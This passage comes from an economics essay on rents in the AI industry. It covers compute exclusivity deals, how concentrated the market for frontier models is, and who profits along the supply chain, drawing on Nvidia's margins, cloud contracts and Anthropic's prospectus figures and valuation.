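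The two approaches can classify the same company differently. A platform's engineers may invent a lot, which Baumol would count as productive, while the platform uses their inventions to show people worse results. Defenders of platforms answer that advertising pays for a service that users get free, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the service could exist without the rent. Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss want platforms to disclose how they allocate attention and earn money from it. A chatbot that recommended products in return for payment would raise the same issue.

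Mushtaq Khan, an economist at SOAS in London, disagrees that government-created rents are mostly waste. He studied poorer countries whose firms could not yet compete abroad, and argued that protected profits can fund a firm while it learns. Whether it learns depends on the state's power to take the profits away if it fails. South Korea gave favoured companies cheap credit in the 1960s and 1970s and withdrew it from poor performers. Pakistan also supported its industrialists in the 1960s, but struggled to withdraw help from firms with powerful friends.

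*Hosting is not capturing* (Bartha, 2026) describes recent support that lacked this kind of discipline. In 2022 the Chinese company CATL announced a €7.3 billion battery plant in Hungary, which the country backed with about €800 million in grants, tax allowances and infrastructure. Support for battery makers depended on their investment, their revenue and the jobs they kept. Officials could consider whether a project would build local skills, but did not have to require it. By 2024 Hungary's battery industry had grown enormously but still did the least valuable work in the supply chain and did not cover its own costs. It may be too early to call the policy a failure, because productivity can fall while firms are still learning, as Bartha acknowledges.

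### Hard cases

An exclusive deal for compute can finance a model or shut out a competitor. Suppose a cloud company supplies $2 billion of compute for a training run with a two-in-three chance of success, in return for the sole right to sell the developer's models for five years. If the run succeeds, the cloud company earns $1 billion a year, but competition would eliminate this income if other cloud companies could sell the same models. Ignoring interest, the company needs $3 billion from a success to break even, so it would not supply the compute without some exclusivity. A promise by the cloud company not to serve the developer's rivals would not protect that investment, and the developer could secure its own supply by reserving capacity.

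Real agreements mix such terms. A 2025 study by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, found that AI partnerships differ in ownership stakes, revenue sharing, control and exclusive rights (cited in Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*). An economist therefore has to judge each clause separately.

Very high pay for researchers looks extractive if the test is whether they would do the work for less. Someone who earns an extra $20 million a year because no one else can do the job as well would presumably do research for much less. But the pay does not come from restricting supply, and it can draw the researcher to the employer who can make the best use of their skill. Job changes also spread knowledge, as Arrow noted, so a bidding war for staff can help rivals imitate the leader. However, Gilbert and Newbery's reasoning suggests that a leader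 may outbid a newcomer because sharing the market would reduce the leader's profits by more than the newcomer could gain, even if the researcher would achieve more at the newcomer. The salary would be the same whether the leader hired the researcher to protect its market or to make better use of their skill, so an economist would have to look at what the researcher did after the move.

In an economic model by Xu and colleagues, a leading AI developer that releases its model openly can help a newcomer compete. A company builds an application on the leader's model, and later a rival model becomes available. The leader chooses its fee and its openness, meaning how easy it makes the model to inspect and adapt. Some of what it publishes also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. Meanwhile, the application company gains experience that helps only with the leader's model. If both developers charge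 the same fee, the company stays with the leader only if this experience saves it at least as much as the leader's openness would save it on the rival's model.

When the customer's experience using the model matters little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. When experience matters more, the developer publishes less in order to keep the customer. When it matters a great deal, the developer charges a low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns more, and it can then publish more. In a numerical example where openness can range from 0 to 1.5, the developer cuts it from 1.5 to about 0.3 when it starts trying to keep the customer, and raises it to a little over 1.1 when it switches to the low fee. Full openness helps rivals in this model, so if entering the market costs them a moderate amount, the developer can publish just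 little enough to make entry unprofitable and then charge a monopoly fee.

The tests conflict most clearly over the low fee. It increases use of the model, which looks like creating supply, but it also keeps the rival from winning the customer. A law that forced full openness would help the rival but remove the developer's reason to keep the fee low. Xu and colleagues show that total welfare can fall as a result, if experience with one model is valuable enough and does not carry over to another. They hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so their result leaves out any effect on the next training run.

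### When a productive rent turns extractive

The cloud company in the example above needed three years of exclusive sales to justify its investment, but the contract runs for five. The investment would have been justified without the $2 billion the company collects in the last two years, under the same clause and at the same price. That $2 billion would be a productive rent only if it paid for something else of value.

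Scherer (2005), in *Technological Innovation and Monopolization*, observes that companies often become dominant by innovating. He adds that Congress clearly intended the offence of monopolizing under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, to involve more than having a monopoly share. An innovator can therefore lawfully stay dominant after it has recovered its costs, and protection may then make it complacent. The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life."

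With an expiry date, officials don't have to identify when a rent stops being useful. But the parties have to choose the date before they know whether the model will succeed. If the true chance of success had been one in two, the cloud company would have needed four years of exclusive sales instead of three.

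## How concentrated the market for frontier models is

A frontier developer may earn an innovation rent, which fades when rivals catch up, or a monopoly rent, which lasts because something keeps rivals out. Which one it earns depends on its market, and people who describe that market often confuse the number of sellers with their power over prices, or with how long that power will last.

Suppose the developer that charges $10 for a software repair costing it $3 has exactly one rival that can do the same repair, and customers see no difference between the two. Either one could win every customer by charging $9, so they undercut each other until the price is close to $3. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Neither seller has market power, the ability to keep prices above cost for long without losing the business to rivals. Now suppose fifty developers can do the repair, but one has built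 its model into a bank's systems, and switching would cost the bank $5 per repair. That developer can charge the bank nearly $8 until the bank rebuilds its systems. A market is contestable if newcomers can displace the leaders, and even a lone seller in such a market has to be careful about its prices.

### Counting the sellers

The usual index of concentration sums the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a working paper published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, reproduced an industry estimate of shares of global spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. ChatGPT had 39 percent, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. OpenAI and Microsoft add 2,421 points to the index as separate firms, or 4,761 if they are counted as a single supplier because Microsoft's AI products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Either way, the market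 was highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which apply that label to any market above 1,800.

Newer figures are patchy, and the OECD economists say that market shares are difficult to obtain. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a law review essay by Goldstein and Salib (2026), cites press reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $25 billion in March 2026 and that Anthropic was narrowing the gap. ChatGPT then had more than 900 million weekly users.

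Many businesses that build AI into their own software use OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to hundreds of models through one connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, which suggests that a large chatbot audience does not guarantee the lead among programmers.

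### Why there might be room for only a few

Korinek and Vipra note that training a model is a large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular use is a smaller one, and answering each request is cheap. This creates economies of scale. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each task costs 10 cents to serve. A developer that serves one billion tasks has an average cost of $1.10 per task, and one that serves ten billion has an average cost of 20 cents. The smaller developer cannot match the larger one's price without losing money. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can edit prose, check computer code and give health advice, which spreads the training cost over many industries.

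The fixed cost of training a frontier model has been rising fast. Epoch AI estimated that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra, trained in 2023, cost $130 million, and that spending on compute for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. Another eight years at that rate would raise the cost for one model to about $1 trillion. Korinek and Vipra warn against reading too much into such extrapolations, since no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

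They add two other scarce inputs. Developers have nearly used up the high-quality text that is publicly available, and by 2024 about 79 percent of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's web crawlers. This favours companies that have their own data, such as Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Facebook. Developers can also generate artificial training data, but that takes compute.

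The other input is talent. Researchers prefer employers that have plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them. Training more people takes years, and fewer researchers are staying in academia to teach them. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022.

### Three markets for data

In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans distinguishes three markets. The first is for training data, from which a model learns, the second is for input data, which it needs to deal with a particular case, and the third is for its predictions. A model that suggests diagnoses, for example, learns from millions of old records but also needs the current patient's test results. According to Korinek and Vipra, Gans thinks training data mainly affects whether a firm can enter a market,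 while input data affects the cost and quality of what firms already sell there.

A company can be strong in one of these markets and weak in another. *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a summary that Gans had the chatbot Claude write and posted online, describes a startup whose model is better than the incumbent's. The startup may still fail if customers receive predictions through a platform that the incumbent has built its own model into.

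Gans concludes that lasting market power depends heavily on whether firms can trade data with one another. If a hospital can sell its records to any developer, no developer gains a permanent advantage from them. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, claims that this trade already thrives and that access to data does not currently keep anyone out of the market. The news sites that block developers suggest a less open market, although their publishers may be waiting for a better price.

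Data from users can reinforce an early lead, but Korinek and Vipra cite Gans's finding that it can instead favour the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. For example, a million new conversations may be much more useful to a developer that has only a million than to one that already has a hundred million.

Goldstein and Salib go further and call user data nearly irrelevant to recent progress. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models mostly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts. Progress depends on how many good practice problems engineers can build. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate. To learn an electrician's job, for instance, a model might have to watch a person over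 video and direct their work.

### How the market could tip

Many digital platform markets began with a crowd of firms losing money. Eventually most firms could not sustain the losses and left, and the one or two survivors earned monopoly rents. Korinek and Vipra think the AI market could develop the same way.

A rough calculation shows how rising costs could reduce the number of developers. Suppose customers pay developers a total of $60 billion above running costs over the life of one generation of models, and a competitive model costs $10 billion to develop. At most six developers can break even. If the next generation costs three times as much to develop and total payments above running costs only double, $120 billion has to cover $30 billion each, so at most four developers can break even. If those payments quadruple, at most eight can. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs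 or expected profits will rise faster. The actual number of developers would probably be lower than this calculation gives, because competition among six or eight firms would push down what customers pay.

Some forces that entrenched the platforms are weaker in frontier AI. People join a social network because their friends use it, but ChatGPT doesn't become more useful to someone when a neighbour signs up. Habit matters in both cases, since users tend to stay with the product they know.

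Another force toward concentration is specific to AI, and Korinek and Vipra call it the intelligence feedback loop. Developers use their own models to write software and help with research, so the developer with the best internal model may build the next one faster and widen its lead. By late 2024, AI was producing more than a quarter of Google's new code. Korinek and Vipra add that the loop widens the lead only if further progress doesn't get harder too fast. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, better tools only let the leader keep its pace, and rivals can still catch up.

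### Ties to suppliers and distributors

Vertical integration, in which firms combine with their suppliers or distributors, can also make a market less competitive. When Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier and was also developing rival models, so it could have harmed OpenAI by restricting its compute. In October 2024 OpenAI asked its new investors, including Nvidia, not to fund its rivals. Google and Microsoft were building models into their email and office software, which gave a chatbot to people who had never chosen one.

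Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that integration can also lower prices. If a cloud company and a developer each add a markup, the customer pays both, whereas a combined firm makes the most profit with a smaller total markup. Integration can also create a competitor. Goldstein and Salib note that Google designed chips for its own use and so became a challenger to Nvidia. They otherwise leave vertical integration out of their analysis, which is a large omission because much of the concern about AI markets is based on it.

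Some of these ties have since loosened. Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, invested in OpenAI in February 2026, and Demirer and colleagues report that Microsoft's cloud began to offer Anthropic's models. Customers can now buy from competing developers through the same cloud, though each cloud company can still favour its own models.

### A forecast and its revision

Korinek and Vipra had been more pessimistic a year earlier. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), they concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than two. They were replying in part to a leaked memo in which a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any real barrier to keep competitors out. They expected strong competition behind the frontier but perhaps only one or a few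 producers at the top, and suggested that governments might have to regulate those producers, including their prices, like public utilities.

When they wrote the draft, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard that asks people which of two models gave the better answer. The leaderboard converts a gap of d points between two models into the chance that the higher-rated one wins:

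1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points in November 2024, so people preferred its answer about 55 percent of the time. It led the original GPT-4 by 154 points, so people preferred its answer over the original GPT-4's about 71 percent of the time. These percentages may understate the differences between models, because people often ask questions that any good model can answer.

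Korinek and Vipra now described competition as fierce and close to Bertrand competition. They noted that xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which showed that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. They dropped the call for price regulation and kept a milder comparison with utilities, which are not allowed to refuse or overcharge particular customers. They had misjudged how long a lead would last, but they did not withdraw the economic argument, and their conclusion still refers to a strong tendency towards concentration.

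### How often the leaders change

The OECD economists call the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning a few firms dominate it, but find that leading positions last only a few months. They track the "AI Economic Frontier", the best performance available at each price. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight over three years, while the number of developers in their data rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

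A cheap model of middling quality is on this frontier if nothing equally good costs less, so the eight developers there may not all be able to match the best model. The measure shows that customers have more good offers at many price levels, but less about the top of the market, where perhaps four companies compete.

OpenRouter's records show rapid turnover too. The ten most used models in late 2025 had only 20 percent of the traffic four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier, according to Demirer and colleagues. Epoch's researchers estimate that GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only about four months. But some of this turnover is developers replacing their own models. A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series, for example, took customers mostly from older Sonnets and hardly affected other developers. Rankings of models can therefore change every few months while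 customers stay with the same company.

OpenRouter's customers also chose a service designed to make switching easy, so they probably switch more than most buyers. Demirer and colleagues checked many of their findings against records of companies that buy models through Microsoft's cloud. More than half of those companies used a single model in any given month. The share using several doubled from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most companies using several still did over 90 percent of their work with one. The researchers think these companies are experimenting with alternatives rather than dividing work among suppliers. A company that tests rivals can switch to one, which limits what its main supplier can charge even if the company rarely switches.

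### Falling prices and expensive favourites

The OECD economists' quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving every year. Demirer and colleagues found a far larger fall, about a thousandfold, for the level of performance that was the best available in 2023. The OECD's index averages over the market, while the thousandfold fall is for one fixed level of ability that was once rare and is now common.

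The fall shows that followers catch up, but not how much profit a developer makes on its newest model. The average price customers paid per token stayed about the same because they kept moving to better, more expensive models.

Open models are the strongest check on prices, because anyone with enough chips can offer them, and more than 20 companies sell access to some of them. They trail the best closed models by four to six months. According to Demirer and colleagues, they cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence but never made up as much as 30 percent of tokens on OpenRouter.

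Customers who pay ten times as much for the same score must be getting something the score does not measure, or be unwilling to switch. If closed models are more reliable, handle long tasks better or come with stronger security promises, the higher price may partly pay for quality, as an innovation rent does. If customers stay out of habit, the developer has some market power. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, and the price gap is not a profit margin, because closed models may also cost more to run.

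Demirer and colleagues also estimated how buyers respond to daily price changes among companies offering the same model. In the short run, a 10 percent price cut raised a seller's usage by only a little more than 10 percent. If customers always responded this way, the seller's most profitable margin, as a share of the price, would by the textbook rule be 1 divided by the percentage increase in usage from a 1 percent price cut. If that increase were 1.25 percent, the margin would be 80 percent. But some sellers of open models offer steep discounts or even free access, so customers presumably respond much more over months than over days. The researchers call the estimate preliminary because they could not fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices.

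### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can produce a given quantity at lower cost than two firms splitting it, so that C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). Legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI fits this definition because models are expensive to train and cheap to use. Goldstein and Salib reply that high fixed costs produce a natural monopoly only if they are large relative to the market. By their rough figures, training GPT-5 may have cost around $1 billion, while serving ChatGPT's users cost perhaps $5 billion a year and OpenAI expected over $13 billion in revenue for 2025. They conclude that a training cost of that size leaves room for competitors.

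The comparison is too favourable because the $1 billion covers only the training run. Epoch's estimate, described earlier, is that OpenAI spent more on all its research in the months before GPT-5 than the model earned while it led.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about imitation is stronger. Better algorithms halve the cost of training a model to a given standard about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $125 million in two years. Performance also rises slowly with compute. If each tenfold increase in spending improves a model by one step, a follower that spends a tenth as much is only one step behind. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model well ahead of the original GPT-4 for a little over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Critics pointed out that DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research.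 Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published figure excludes it too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's method cheaply.

They conclude that a developer can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its model can do and no open model can. That set of tasks shrinks as open models catch up and grows with each new model the developer releases. The set's commercial value could be large even if the technical gap is small. Anthropic, for instance, earns most of its revenue from models only months old.

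Much of the disagreement is about which cost to count. Korinek and Vipra focus on the cost of staying at the frontier, which has been rising about threefold a year. Goldstein and Salib emphasise the cost of reaching a level another firm has already reached, which is falling. Both trends can continue together, with a few firms at the frontier and many others a few months behind. The followers set the price if most customers are content with last year's ability, while the leaders set it if customers always want the newest model.

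Goldstein and Salib also describe a 2045 scenario in which four giant AI companies have no market power. Each has revenue of $10 trillion a year, but competition holds its profit to 1 percent of that, or $100 billion. They regard a little market power as useful because it funds innovation. Similarly, Aghion and his colleagues found that innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition. Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now.

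### Signs that contestability is ending

The first visible effect of rising costs would be developers leaving the market. Korinek and Vipra suspect that rising costs had already contributed to such exits in 2024, when Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. If the number of independent frontier developers shrank while total revenue kept growing, that would suggest that costs were growing faster than the market.

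The effect of AI on its owner's research is harder to see from outside, because a lag measured in months can hide it. At Korinek's earlier figure of a tenfold annual increase in effective compute, a rival six months behind has about a third of the leader's effective compute. If AI assistance raised the pace to a hundredfold a year for everyone, the same six months would leave the rival with a tenth. Studies of how far open models lag should therefore count the tasks those models cannot yet do, as well as the months they trail.

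A leader could also keep its best model for its own use or offer it only to chosen partners. The OECD economists warn that such selective access can favour large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. Restricting access would also slow imitation, since developers can build a cheap model by training it on a better model's answers. Rivals would lose access even if the leader had sound security reasons for the restriction.

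Many firms now try several models, and a cheaper or better one can gain ground within months. If an equally capable model appeared at half the price and few customers switched, that would point to lock-in and market power. The spread of agents makes lock-in more likely, because a company that has connected an agent to its files, payment systems and security software must test all of those connections again if it replaces the model. The OECD economists expect security concerns to raise switching costs and to favour integrated firms that sell AI and protection together.

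The OECD economists caution that competition can weaken even as token prices keep falling, because an integrated company can sell cheap access to its model and earn the money back on the cloud contract or office software that comes with it.

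## Who earns rents along the AI supply chain

Falling token prices do not show who keeps the money that customers still spend on AI. A developer may pass most of it on to the companies that sell it chips and compute, and its shareholders may already have gained from profits that the business has yet to earn. Published accounts help to trace the money. Anthropic first published its accounts in its October 2026 prospectus and updated them on 2 November, while OpenAI has published none.

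### Nvidia's margin

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent. After $9.2 billion in research, salaries and other operating expenses, its operating profit was $77.5 billion, so customers paid about $3 for every $1 the company spent.

A small part of that profit only matches what the owners' money could earn elsewhere. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers, most of them for future purchases, reached $390 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Even if the owners had already tied up that whole sum, a 10 percent annual return on it would be just under $10 billion a quarter. The cost of past research also explains little of the remaining profit. A year earlier, Nvidia's operating expenses were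 $5.8 billion a quarter, so one quarter's profit today would cover more than three years of spending at that rate. The accounts leave little doubt that Nvidia earns a rent of tens of billions of dollars a quarter.

The type of rent is less clear. Some of it rewards innovation, since Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments. Some is a scarcity rent, because factories cannot quickly make more chips. If Nvidia halved its prices tomorrow, cloud companies would get hardly any more chips this year and would keep the savings. There may also be a monopoly rent, because many customers have written their software for Nvidia's chips, though large buyers can work around this. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its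 compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Nvidia does not seem to be holding back supply, since its commitments to suppliers more than tripled in six months. But it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders during the quarter, about three times its operating expenses, so it would probably keep designing chips even if it earned much less. Imitation has not yet worn down its margin, which was 73.4 percent a year ago. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects 71 to 72 percent next quarter, on higher revenue. Higher memory prices could explain such a dip as easily as competition could. If memory prices are the cause, part of the rent would be moving to memory makers such as Micron.

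For now, it is fairly clear that Nvidia could lose much of its rent and still continue its own work. That does not mean a government should tax the rent away, because high margins give AMD, Google and Amazon a reason to spend money on competing chips, and that spending is the most likely way for the rent to shrink.

### Cloud companies

Just over half of Nvidia's revenue, $60.1 billion, came from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Their returns on AI are harder to see because Amazon, Microsoft and Google report cloud results that mix AI compute with storage, databases and web hosting. A high cloud margin therefore does not show what they earn by leasing GPUs.

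Whether a cloud company earns a rent also depends on how long its chips stay useful. Suppose it spends $10 billion on chips and collects $3 billion a year from them after running costs. To recover the money with a 10 percent return, it needs about $2.6 billion a year if the chips last five years, and about $3.2 billion if they last four. It therefore earns a rent of almost $0.4 billion a year in the first case and fails to cover its costs in the second. Nobody knows yet how long the chips that companies are installing now will stay useful.

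Anthropic has agreed to pay $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. These suppliers should accept lower margins because guaranteed payment reduces their risk, though the guarantee depends on Anthropic's ability to pay. Anthropic also spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which is more expensive, and the sellers presumably collected a scarcity rent.

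That rent may not last. The five largest hyperscalers have signed $2.8 trillion of leases, purchase commitments and other contracts that do not yet appear on their balance sheets, according to an estimate by the ratings agency Moody's cited in The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). If all that capacity arrives and demand falls short, some cloud companies will not even recover their costs.

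Cloud companies also take a cut when they resell Claude. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The 19-cent difference includes advertising as well as the resellers' share, so the size of their cut is unknown. If it far exceeds the cost of finding and billing a customer, the excess is a rent on access to customers, which looks more extractive than a rent on scarce chips. So far, the income from leasing compute looks mostly like quasi-rent with a temporary scarcity rent on top, but this conclusion is tentative.

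### What the developers' accounts show

Most of the figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus but not the interim ones, so the 2026 figures carry less assurance.

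| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.3 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Operating result | −8.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Net result | −42.0 | −80.7 | −23.3 |

The net losses come mostly from the rising value of the convertible notes. The operating result is more informative, and it has improved from a loss larger than revenue to a loss of about 3 percent of revenue. The third-quarter loss included a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, operating profit for the first nine months of 2026 would have been about $0.7 billion, or 2 percent of revenue.

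Selling access to Claude has become very profitable by itself. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. It runs its chips as one pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost between customers and research, so it could be overstating this margin. In the first half of 2026, it attributed $2.4 billion of costs to serving customers. If serving customers had accounted for half of the compute bill, Anthropic would still have kept about 73 cents of each dollar.

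In the first half of 2026, research, training and the rest of the business cost about $14.6 billion, more than the $13.9 billion margin left after serving customers. On present figures, that margin is clearly mostly a quasi-rent, because the owners have yet to earn even an ordinary return from the business. It is also productive by the simplest test, because Anthropic could not pay for its next model without either the margin or more money from investors. Its value to society is less clear, because society may not need several developers to pay for very similar models. The accounts also do not show how much of the price reflects customers' reluctance to switch. A developer can charge a monopoly price and still make no profit if it spends the proceeds on keeping up with rivals.

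OpenAI's finances are less clear. *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the sale would not happen this year. A confidential filing lets regulators see the accounts before the public does. Outsiders know OpenAI's revenue, more than $25 billion a year in March 2026, only from press reports. They know its compute bill, losses and gross margin only from leaks or from estimates such as Epoch AI's.

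### Paying for profits that do not exist yet

On its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion, although it had just reported an operating loss. A share is a claim on all the company's future profits, so its price can be high even when current profits are zero or negative.

Suppose investors want a 10 percent annual return, and Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no more shares. Its value then has to grow from $2 trillion to about $5.2 trillion in ten years. If investors value the company at 20 times annual profit, it has to earn about $260 billion a year by then. Nvidia is earning at about that rate now, with a net profit of $65.3 billion last quarter. The $260 billion is an average over good and bad outcomes. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of success and is otherwise worthless, it has to earn about $780 billion a year when it succeeds.

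Most of Anthropic's market price is a bet on economic rent. A company that will only earn what its owners could get elsewhere is worth roughly the money they have put into it. Investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic by the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The public offering and a private sale to chip and cloud companies raised at most another $107.3 billion, the total given in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The remaining $1.75 trillion or so of the price is what investors will pay today for future profits above an ordinary return.

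Investors keep revising how much rent they expect Anthropic to earn. They valued the company at $965 billion in May and at roughly $2 trillion in October, then cut that to about $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its figures, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share in November again implied about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that noteholders and others have a right to receive. The first trade was at $111.50. Morningstar, a research firm, put the fair value at $92, while Melius Research set a target of $155 for two years later. The valuation swung by half a trillion dollars in a few weeks with little change in the business, which suggests that the evidence only weakly constrains estimates of the rent.

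### Early shareholders and star researchers

At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held Anthropic stakes worth more than $100 billion. How much of that is rent depends on the odds they faced when they invested. If a company invested $5 billion five years ago in a venture with a one-in-ten chance of success, it would need a stake worth about $80 billion on success to earn an average of 10 percent a year. A $100 billion stake would then include only about $20 billion of rent. If the chance was one in five, the company would need only $40 billion, and the other $60 billion would be rent. Any conclusion about whether early shareholders earned rents is weak, because outsiders cannot see the odds and tend to look only at ventures that succeeded. Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic, so they may have been willing to accept a lower return on their investment to win its business.

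Someone who later buys shares at $111.50 pays for the expected profits in advance, and will earn only an ordinary return if those profits arrive on schedule. The earlier owners collect the rent when they sell. An extractive rent is therefore awkward to remove afterwards, because a tax or a price limit would hurt later buyers, who never received it. For now, much of the early owners' gain exists only on paper, since holders of more than 0.5 percent of the shares cannot sell all of their holdings for up to a year.

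Employees also hold shares, and those other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of theirs from the first day. Anthropic has about 5,300 staff, and thezvi calculates that it earns more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee. Its star researchers almost certainly earn scarcity rents, but how much is uncertain because developers rarely disclose individual pay. Because researchers hold shares, their rents also depend on the company's expected profits. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, $2.5 billion in the third quarter, excludes the expense of share-based pay, so it counts some of what staff receive as profit for the owners.

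### Will the windfall come?

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who invests in AI, expects the owners of AI companies to earn less than they hope. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) writes that many AI executives and investors privately believe the first company to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, will collect something close to the world's white-collar wage bill, about $30 trillion a year. He argues that competition passes such gains on to customers. If AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, a $4 loaf falls towards 40 cents. He expects AI prices to fall in the same way, and notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4 Pro when Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. He also expects demand for AI to level off, as energy use per person did in rich countries,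 while training costs keep rising.

Graylin compares today's AI leaders with Cisco, which sold internet networking equipment. Cisco's market value peaked at about $555 billion in March 2000 and then fell by more than 85 percent, although its revenue kept growing, and its shares did not regain their peak until December 2025. The comparison fits Nvidia better than Anthropic, because Cisco sold equipment and already made large profits. Cisco's history is evidence that investors can overpay for real profits, which is a weaker conclusion than that AI companies will earn none.

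Anthropic's results since Graylin wrote in June 2026 support both sides. Although a rival charges one twenty-ninth as much, customers still pay prices that leave Anthropic 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, and revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter. But growth is slowing (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). According to The Irish Times, the former analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88 percent in February to 4 percent in September, though 4 percent a month is still about 60 percent a year. Five customers supply roughly a quarter of revenue (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*). Anthropic also owes $69.8 billion on its commitments over the next twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace.

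His argument weakens the case for a windfall of tens of trillions of dollars more than it weakens the case for Anthropic's share price. The $260 billion in annual profit that would justify a $2 trillion valuation is less than 1 percent of the white-collar wage bill of $30 trillion. But many companies need a share. If AI eventually produces gains as large as that wage bill, and innovators keep the 2.2 percent that Nordhaus estimated for the American economy, they would receive $660 billion a year. Nvidia at its present profit and Anthropic at its required profit would take about $520 billion of that, leaving $140 billion for OpenAI, Google, the cloud companies and everyone else. If the gains are a third as large, innovators would receive $220 billion, less than Nvidia alone earns now.

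Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data centre products last quarter, more than six times Anthropic's revenue. It can earn that much today because others expect to earn a lot from AI later. Cloud companies can pay for chips partly out of older businesses such as advertising and retail, but they too are buying ahead of demand. A loss of confidence in future AI profits would therefore reduce Nvidia's rent quickly, even if chatbots kept improving.

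Graylin acknowledges that the bread in his example gets cheaper only if competition survives. According to thezvi, Anthropic's business plan depends on a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If the loop widened one developer's lead enough, open models could no longer hold down that developer's prices, and its owners could collect far more than innovators usually do. So far, followers have stayed within months of the leaders.

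### What customers keep

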